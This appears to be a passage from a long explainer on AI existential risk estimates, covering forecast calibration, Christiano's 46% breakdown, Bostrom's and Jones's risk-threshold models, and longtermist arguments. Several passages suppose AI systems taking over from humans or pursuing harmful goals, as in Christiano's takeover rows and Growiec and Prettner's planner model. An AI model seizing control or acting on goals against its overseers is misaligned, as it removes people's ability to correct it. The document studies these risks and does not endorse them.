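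Similarly, two people can both estimate a 50% chance of disaster for different reasons. One may be torn between thinking disaster is almost certain and almost impossible. The other may believe the outcome depends on a few close political decisions that nobody can predict. If researchers proved that advanced AI is easy to control, the first person's estimate might drop to nearly 0%, while the second's might hardly change.

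Someone who gives a confident 50% claims to know AI as well as one can know the second coin. That knowledge could come from a long record of outcomes, or from a good theory, which is how someone who understands dice can give the odds before the first roll. Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations build advanced AI, and there is no good theory of how societies fare with machines more capable than themselves.

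Much more evidence will also arrive in the next few years, from safety tests, accidents and new laws. A person who says 50% today should therefore expect her estimate to change considerably, without knowing whether it will rise or fall. If she can predict that the next talk she attends will raise her estimate, she should raise it now. Many people in the Harvard audience could probably have guessed which way a talk on that book would move their estimates.

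An estimate can be too resilient. If the second coin landed heads a hundred times in a row, the formula would give only a 54.5% chance of another head, but a sensible observer would suspect somebody had swapped the coin. Similarly, a long safety record with today's AI systems might deserve little weight if the next ones work differently.

### How a constant 50% scores

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

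If events of a certain kind happen with frequency q, and a forecaster always gives probability f, her average score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

She can't avoid the first part, but the second is a penalty that depends on how far her forecast is from the true frequency. When that frequency is 10%, forecasting 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average. Forecasting 50% adds a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16, for an average of 0.25.

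| Forecast | True frequency 10% | True frequency 50% | True frequency 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The middle row explains much of the appeal of 50%, because no other forecast has such a mild worst case. It is also the best choice for someone who finds all three frequencies equally plausible, since forecasts of 10% and 90% would both average 0.41. But she then has to defend that judgement, and in particular explain why 90% is as plausible as 10%.

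The Brier score is a poor guide to how much an error matters. When the true frequency is 10%, forecasting 1% scores about 0.098 on average, barely worse than the 0.09 for forecasting 10%. But if a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk is about 4.8%, so a forecaster who said 1% would accept a gamble that she should refuse at the true risk of 10%.

Good calibration doesn't help defend a 50% estimate either, because anyone can achieve it without knowing anything. If a coin toss decides whether each yes-or-no question on a list asks about an event or its opposite, about half of the answers will be "yes", so a person who says 50% every time will be well calibrated. A useful track record has to include forecasts well above and well below 50%.

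### The case for a number in the middle

Estimates close to 0% or 100% need strong evidence, and most evidence about machines that nobody has built yet is weak. Someone who starts at even odds can lower her probability of a bad outcome to 10% only with evidence that is nine times as probable if AI turns out well as if it turns out badly. To reach 1%, she needs evidence that is 99 times as probable. If she thinks all her evidence together has a likelihood ratio of at most three in either direction, her estimate should stay between 25% and 75%.

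This reasoning starts from even odds, which ignorance alone can't justify. A person who starts at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, so 50% is a bold claim for her. A commenter on titotal's post argues for low starting points in general, because most claims that could be true are false. For example, nobody should give even odds that the universe rests on a giant turtle.

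The more specific a claim is, the lower the starting estimate should be. "AI will kill everyone by 2040" describes one narrow kind of future, so a low starting estimate seems right. Starting near 50% is much more reasonable for "AI will do more harm than good," which covers a huge range of futures, and this makes a 50% estimate easier to defend for that claim.

Balanced evidence supports a 50% estimate only for someone who already had a good reason to start at 50%. Some people choose 50% because the arguments on each side seem about equally strong, but when the evidence balances, Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were. Suppose that worrying test results triple the odds of a catastrophe and that good progress in controlling AI systems divides them by three. Someone who started at 10% is then back at 10%.

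Disagreement among experts is another reason to avoid extremes. The disagreement is about fundamentals, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, show by sorting expert opinion into three groups:

- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI and die out or permanently lose power.
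- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over a large share of human work without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

The first two doctrines agree that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful but disagree about whether its operators can control it. The third rejects the shared premise. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman recently doubted it too in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, where he argues that AI systems have improved parts of their own design under human direction but haven't come close to improving themselves without it. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many components of a cell but not a working one. If he is right, explosive self-improvement becomes less likely, but a dictator could still use less capable systems to hold on to power.

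A person who can't choose between the three doctrines might well end up near 50%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 80% if the extinction doctrine is right, 50% if the dominance doctrine is right (since the winner might be a tyrant) and 5% if the replacement doctrine is right. Giving each doctrine one third yields 45%. Giving 60% to replacement and 20% to each of the others yields 29%. The total depends heavily on the weights, and the fact that Amadori and colleagues found three groups is not a good enough reason to weight the doctrines equally. They also note that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

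The surveys show more directly what experts think, and no expert group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was above 25%. Someone who defers to experts because she has no opinion of her own should end up well below 50%. To defend 50%, she has to explain what most experts have missed.

### How Paul Christiano reached 46%

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a nearly 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That figure is the sum of a set of estimates he published.

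| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones, and a takeover follows at some point | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

He can add these numbers because he defined the outcomes not to overlap. The 9%, for example, leaves out deaths caused by an AI takeover. Critics can also challenge one row at a time. Someone who would lower the 9% to 3% but accepts the other numbers gets a total of 40%.

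Christiano's 46% total includes outcomes in which most people survive, so it would be wrong to report it as the chance that AI kills everyone. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within those ten years, with 11% from takeovers and the 9% from other causes. Takeovers account for 22 of the 46 points, so he thought about half of them would leave most people alive. He also thought a takeover might not be objectively terrible, although he expected it to be pretty bad on average. The 22% figure is the better one to compare with other people's estimates of losing control of AI.

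The 7% has no deadline, although the total covers only ten years. And a war that killed most humans might not irreversibly ruin the future, because the survivors might eventually rebuild. Both problems suggest that 46% is slightly too high for what it is meant to measure. The remaining 54% includes disappointing futures and later disasters, so it is not the probability of a good future. Nearly even odds also don't imply that the expected value is close to zero.

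Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. The odds at 66% are about four times the odds at 33%. Only his 15% estimate for a takeover by human-built AI systems was closely related to his work, and he advised against relying even on that.

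### What a confident 50% has to show

Christiano's total is a reasonable model for a tentative 50%. He defined what counts as a bad outcome, assigned a probability to each kind, and warned readers that the total could easily change. Other people can disagree with it without guessing what he meant.

A person who is confident in 50% has more to prove:

- She needs a positive reason for her starting point, such as a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory.
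- She has to say how strong the evidence on each side is, and why it leads to 50% rather than 25% or 75%.
- She has to explain why the tests, accidents and research of the next few years are unlikely to change her mind much.
- She should have a good record on related questions that have already been settled, such as how fast AI would improve or whether particular safety methods would work.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. One way to test it is to ask her what her estimate would become if an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed people within the next five years, and what it would become if nothing like that happened. If she answers 80% and 25%, her 50% is tentative, however firmly she states it. Her answers also imply a probability for the accident, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome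 is. Here that probability is about 45%. If that seems far too high to her, at least one of her three numbers is wrong.

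## How much risk would the benefits justify for people alive today?

For people alive today, the risk of catastrophe that the benefits of advanced AI would justify depends mostly on whether AI would make them live much longer. If it would, someone who cares only about how long she herself can expect to live might accept a very high risk. If AI would only make her richer, even infinite wealth may not justify a risk above a few per cent.

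### When superintelligence would raise life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. It rests on three assumptions:

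- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30).
- If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age in rich countries die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.
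- If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

If p is the probability that everyone dies, launching gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 when

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the break-even formula from earlier, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67%.

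Bostrom presents the 97% as a result about life expectancy, not as a risk that humanity should accept. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also labels a table of such thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and some readers have understandably taken the number as a recommendation.

The 97% depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people don't, and economists represent this with a discount rate, which makes each year count slightly less than the one before. If a person has a constant yearly chance of death m and a discount rate ρ, her remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. With a 3% discount rate, the 40-year life (m = 2.5%) is worth about 18 years and the 1,400-year life about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. At that rate, extending the longer life further hardly matters, because even immortality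 would raise the threshold only to 45%.

### From whether to when

Few people who want to slow AI down want to forgo it forever. Bostrom therefore also asks how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk every year. In his model, a year's delay means that about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. It also makes the launch safer for everyone else. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

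(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death today (1/40), m₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. (For a fall of 5% a year, r is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051.) The table applies the formula to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
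|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. But if a launch is almost certain to kill everyone and research can't make it safer, the best choice is never to launch.

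Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the model, launching after 8.8 years, when the risk would still be 32%, would give people alive today a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but about 71% of them would have died by then, and their life expectancy would be 414 years.

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences one at a time. Here is what his formulas give for the same example:

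| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 3% discount rate, and life after the launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same, and extra life has diminishing value | About 9 years | 31% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of later centuries, while death at launch would still take away the years people value most. A better life after launch makes people more impatient to reach it.

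Most people wouldn't take a coin toss that would double their remaining years on heads and kill them on tails. In the last row, Bostrom accounts for this by raising the amount of life (discounted and adjusted for quality) to the power 0.74, so that twice as much life is worth only about 1.67 times as much. He takes this exponent from studies of how people trade off years of life.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is about three times as high because he gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, set so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Most deaths come in old age, so a delay of a few years would lead to fewer deaths than he assumes, and the best waits would be longer.

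The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again after the easiest problems are solved. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely.

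He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous her system is. She gives equal probability to seven levels of risk, which average 50%: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. In the model, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk. If she ran a test straight away, a pass would lower her estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. She should therefore launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

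### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a different benefit, that AI could make people much richer. Whether this is worth a risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. An extra $1,000 means much more to a poor person than to a millionaire. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility measures how good a person's life is. They describe the curvature with a number, γ (gamma), which is higher when extra money loses its value faster.

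Jones sets the utility of death at zero and values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The table shows what this implies for two values of γ. Utility is 6 + ln c when γ = 1 (log utility) and 7 − 1/c when γ = 2, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
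| Same as today | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

The right-hand column is an example of bounded utility, meaning there is a ceiling on how good money can make a year of life. An average American who values money this way already has six sevenths of the maximum. Even if AI would make her infinitely wealthy today, she should refuse if the chance of dying were more than one in seven. With log utility there is no ceiling, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk.

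In Jones's first model, people decide how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. He made up the 1% for illustration. People should continue as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6, and 1% × 6 is less than 10%, so they should start. As they get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when the value reaches 10.

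With log utility this takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with log utility, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

In Jones's second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Either everyone dies immediately or the economy grows faster from then on. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest risk worth taking is 35% with almost log utility (γ = 1.01), 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3.

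Making the AI even more productive barely changes the results for higher values of γ. If it delivered infinite consumption immediately, the threshold for γ = 2 would be 7.1%. This is half of the one in seven calculated above, because people gain less from AI when ordinary growth would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway. With almost log utility, the threshold would rise to 93%. Jones finds it unappealing that people with log utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and he notes that economists often use values of γ above 1.

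### What longer lives add

Jones's thresholds rise sharply if AI also improves medicine. Suppose it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the threshold then rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3. This is because a longer life adds more years, while extra wealth can only improve each year up to the ceiling. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since both are risks of dying.

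His formula gives a threshold of about 50% for γ = 2 if AI improves medicine enough to cut the yearly chance of death to 1 in 1,400, as Bostrom hopes. A person who accepted all these assumptions and put the risk at 50/50 would be almost indifferent between adopting AI now and never adopting it.

Jones counts people born later as well as those alive today. But the thresholds would be the same if nobody else were born and people discounted their own future by 1% a year, so they also apply to someone who cares only about people alive today.

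### Paying to reduce the risk

Even if advanced AI is worth the risk, it may be worth spending a lot to reduce that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of around $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of GDP each year could be justified.

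If the spending removed only half of the risk, only half as much would be justified. Jones's full model allows for differences in effectiveness, and in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In an early draft of the paper, he compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

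This is difficult partly because the money would have to address very different dangers. Jones worries that someone could use AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus, and that a superintelligent AI could itself wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice (Gilson, 2026).

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. On this view, a voter can support such spending without unusual beliefs about the distant future.

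### A planner who fears later disasters too

Jones treats the danger as a single event, but AI could also benefit people for decades and then destroy them. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner include this possibility in *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026). They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two worlds. In one, humans keep making the important decisions and the economy grows by 1.75% a year, as it has in the past. In the other, AI takes over those decisions, and the economy could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown by 20% to 30% a year.

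In the model, explosive growth comes with a risk of extinction because humans make decisions slowly. People who insisted on approving every important choice would be safer but would hold the economy back. An AI that took over might have harmful goals from the start, or it might begin with good goals and fail to correct them when circumstances change, for example by ignoring a pollutant that turns out to be deadly.

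Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a lot to prevent extinction from advanced AI. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all. This changes only if utility is unbounded, because the gains from explosive growth can then outweigh the loss of humanity's future. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

Their formula for utility, with consumption C measured as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, is

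u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ (theta) plays the same role as Jones's γ. For θ above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). Someone who consumes ten times the minimum already has 90% of the maximum if θ = 2, but only 68% if θ = 1.5. So the existence of a ceiling doesn't by itself make every gamble a bad one. It also matters how close to the ceiling people already are.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual attitudes to risk support them. But they warn that those studies may be a poor guide to extinction. The same number has to describe both how people spread their spending over a lifetime and how much risk they would accept for all of humanity, and nobody knows whether the two are related.

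### The thresholds compared

Each threshold below is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching.

| Model | Benefit if AI goes well | How people value it | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | Every year counts equally | 33% |
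| Jones | 10% growth | Almost log utility | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | Bounded, γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth | Bounded, γ = 3 | 1.9% |
| Jones | Infinite consumption | Bounded, γ = 2 | 7.1% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the mortality | Bounded, γ = 2 | 29% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the mortality | Bounded, γ = 3 | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Explosive growth | Bounded | Low, and the planner may refuse altogether |
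| Growiec and Prettner | Explosive growth | Unbounded | Can be high |

A 50% risk is above every numerical threshold in the table except 97%. The AI researchers' median of 10% is above some thresholds and below others. With γ = 2, it is too high if AI only brings growth but acceptable if AI also halves mortality. Two people who agree about the danger and the value of money can therefore disagree about whether to build advanced AI because only one expects it to slow ageing.

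All three models give death a value of zero and leave out outcomes worse than death. Someone who fears permanent enslavement more than extinction should use lower risk thresholds.

### Would AI really lengthen lives?

Nobody has shown that any technology can keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds for centuries. Bostrom considers his figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people now. Suppose a sceptic sees only a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence gives people 1,400 years, and assumes that otherwise they still have 40. The average is then 176 years, and the threshold is still 77%, but a 3% discount rate lowers it to about 7%. A person who doubts the medicine and discounts the future has little reason to accept a large risk for the sake of a longer life.

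Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than they would normally face in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

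Other people doubt that a much longer life would be worth having. One version of this doubt, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that life beyond about seventy adds little. He replies that old age seems unattractive today because of illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but people so reluctant to give up a few months might also refuse to risk the rest of their lives for a chance of living for centuries.

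### Consent and fairness

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. If people were asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

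Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't consider his approach the correct view overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and so is worth working out separately. This is a fair defence of studying the question, but it doesn't address the point about consent. A patient can refuse surgery even if it would raise her life expectancy, but no individual could opt out of the launch of superintelligence.

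The life-expectancy calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would also leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. Jones, by contrast, acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this would justify lower thresholds than his.

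The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with ten expected years left should launch immediately, and someone with sixty should wait almost 15 years. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. In Jones's first model, poorer people also have more reason to take the risk. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an average American should reject the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it.

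The decision may not reflect any of these groups' interests. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make it, and think their careers suggest they are unusually willing to accept existential risk. Competition may also push them to take gambles that most people would refuse.

### Children and descendants

Parents and grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of children, who have more years left in which to benefit. Bostrom answers that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who may die before a later launch, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

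This reply covers only people who are already alive. Haggstrom says he also cares about future generations, and many people would be distressed to think that humanity might end with them. Even moderate concern of this kind makes a large difference. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait about 22 years instead of 9. That would lower the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

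Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for caring more about extinction than about one's own death. A person who dies may leave descendants, but not if everyone dies at once. People might therefore accept a risk for themselves that they would reject for humanity as a whole.

### Waiting as a third option

Even when the risk is below the threshold, waiting may be better than launching now. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety work can't lower the risk any further, and only then apply calculations like his. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported that an error had affected his results on the best length of a pause, and that with the corrected code, pausing is better in some cases.

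Bostrom agrees that a well-timed pause can help but gives many ways in which a real one could go wrong:

- A pause that comes too early could seem pointless, leaving people less willing to stop when it matters.
- Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries.
- Computer chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends.
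- A temporary ban could become permanent, especially if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer another delay.

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, and in the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, six months of safety work would lower it only to about 49%. A pause that short is useful only if, once the system exists, research speeds up as much as he expects. Otherwise the companies or their governments would have to agree on a longer one.

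## How does the answer change if future generations and other minds count?

If people who might live in the distant future count as much as people alive today, making advanced AI safe matters far more than getting it soon. But this doesn't show that building it is a good bet, because humanity could survive and still have a disappointing or even terrible future. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can foresee such distant effects well enough to judge.

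### Existing people and possible people

Suppose a virus painlessly made everyone infertile tomorrow, but everyone alive still lived a long and happy life. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so this would be a fairly small loss, mostly the sadness of being the last generation. On the total view, the value of the world is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The virus would be one of the worst things that could happen, because it would prevent every later happy life.

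Bostrom (2003) explains in *Astronomical Waste* why a person-affecting view offers future people little protection in practice, even if somebody is going to be born. Any decision that greatly affects the future also changes who has children and when, so different people come into existence. A choice about AI therefore leaves hardly any future people better or worse off, because under a different choice they wouldn't have existed.

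### A small risk against a long delay

Bostrom estimates how much humanity loses by developing advanced technology slowly. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay in settling them would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for each second of delay. If computers could run human minds, a century of delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

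This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, he calculates, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (The phrase has since shifted its meaning. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use it now usually mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion into space, not of delay.)

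The argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, it will last another million years with 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion future lives in total. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would then add an average of one trillion lives, over 100 times the number of people alive now.

To compare this with a delay, let T be the length of the future, s the chance of survival and Δ the improvement that waiting would bring. If the years spent waiting count for nothing, the longest delay worth accepting is

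T × Δ / (s + Δ)

With T at a million years, s at 80% and Δ at one percentage point, this is about 12,300 years.

| How future lives count | Longest delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Equally, for a billion years | 12.3 million years |
| Equally, for a million years | 12,300 years |
| 1% less for each year further away, for a million years | 1.2 years |

Bostrom thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting of future lives, but the last row shows that a constant yearly discount rate leaves little of it. Giving all future people the same reduced weight weakens it much less. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* recounts an argument by Yudkowsky that the weight of future people need only be within some reasonable factor of the weight of present people. If each of the next twelve generations counts for a tenth as much as ours, together they outweigh it.

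Delaying AI also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. In the earlier example, the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Suppose that other dangers also have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful launch would remove them. Humanity would then be most likely to survive if people waited about 64 years, until the risk from AI was about 2%, compared with the best wait of 8.8 years for people alive today. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the best wait for humanity's survival would be about 22 years.

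Counting future generations does not make it better never to build advanced AI, because future people are among both the losses if AI goes badly and the gains if it goes well. If humanity would survive safely without advanced AI, but a successful launch would make the future ten times as valuable, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Counting future people makes a large difference only when people could launch later at a lower risk.

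On a person-affecting view, Bostrom's 2003 paper does not give safety such clear priority. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy a much better future, extinction would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty and disease. If some people might live long enough, reaching that future quickly matters too. Bostrom thinks it is hard to rule out a chance of at least 1% that some will, because technological forecasts have a poor record.

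### Surviving is not the same as flourishing

These calculations treat survival as success, which is too generous if the survivors waste most of what they could have had. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill separates the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century from the value of the future if it does. He measures value on a scale from 0% for extinction to 100% for the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

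His illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best one, which he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best future's value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Improving that future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the risk.

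The 10% seems oddly low for a civilisation that has avoided disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a world of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature, and then ask what could still be badly wrong with it:

- It might be tiny compared with what was possible. If larger happy populations are better, staying in one solar system could lose almost everything.
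- It might treat digital minds as property. If those minds have moral status and greatly outnumber humans, most of its inhabitants could be much worse off than they need to be.
- It might misunderstand wellbeing, for example by filling the world with blissful beings who have no friendships, knowledge or freedom.
- Whoever reached distant resources first might keep them for good.

People in such a world might never notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that slavery and the subjugation of women often seemed normal, sometimes even to the victims.

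They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum, so one very low factor would make the total value low. In their simplest model, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum.

The factors are probably not independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be one sixth, or about 17%, which is much higher but still far from the best.

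It is less clear whether this scale measures what people care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if getting it for certain would be worse than a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to choose the gamble, because it imposes a large risk on other people. Readers who find it absurd even to call the gamble better probably value futures in a way that makes a good one easier to reach.

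The transition to advanced AI could make flawed values or institutions permanent. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, twenty more years of preparation could be valuable even if they didn't make extinction less likely. But a future worth 10% of the best one might still be far better than the present, so falling short of the best future is not by itself a reason to call AI net bad.

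### Futures worse than extinction

The five-factor model can't produce a future worth less than zero, but a real future might be. Researchers use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if a civilisation created vast numbers of digital workers that suffered and had no rights.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, the world may be no better now than it was centuries ago, even though humans are much richer. Greater wealth and better technology would then be weak evidence that a future will be good overall.

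Even a small chance of a terrible future can change the sign of the expected value. Here is an example with invented numbers, where extinction again counts as zero:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 70% | +10 | +7 |
| Extinction | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Terrible future | 2% | −500 | −10 |
| Expected value | | | **−3** |

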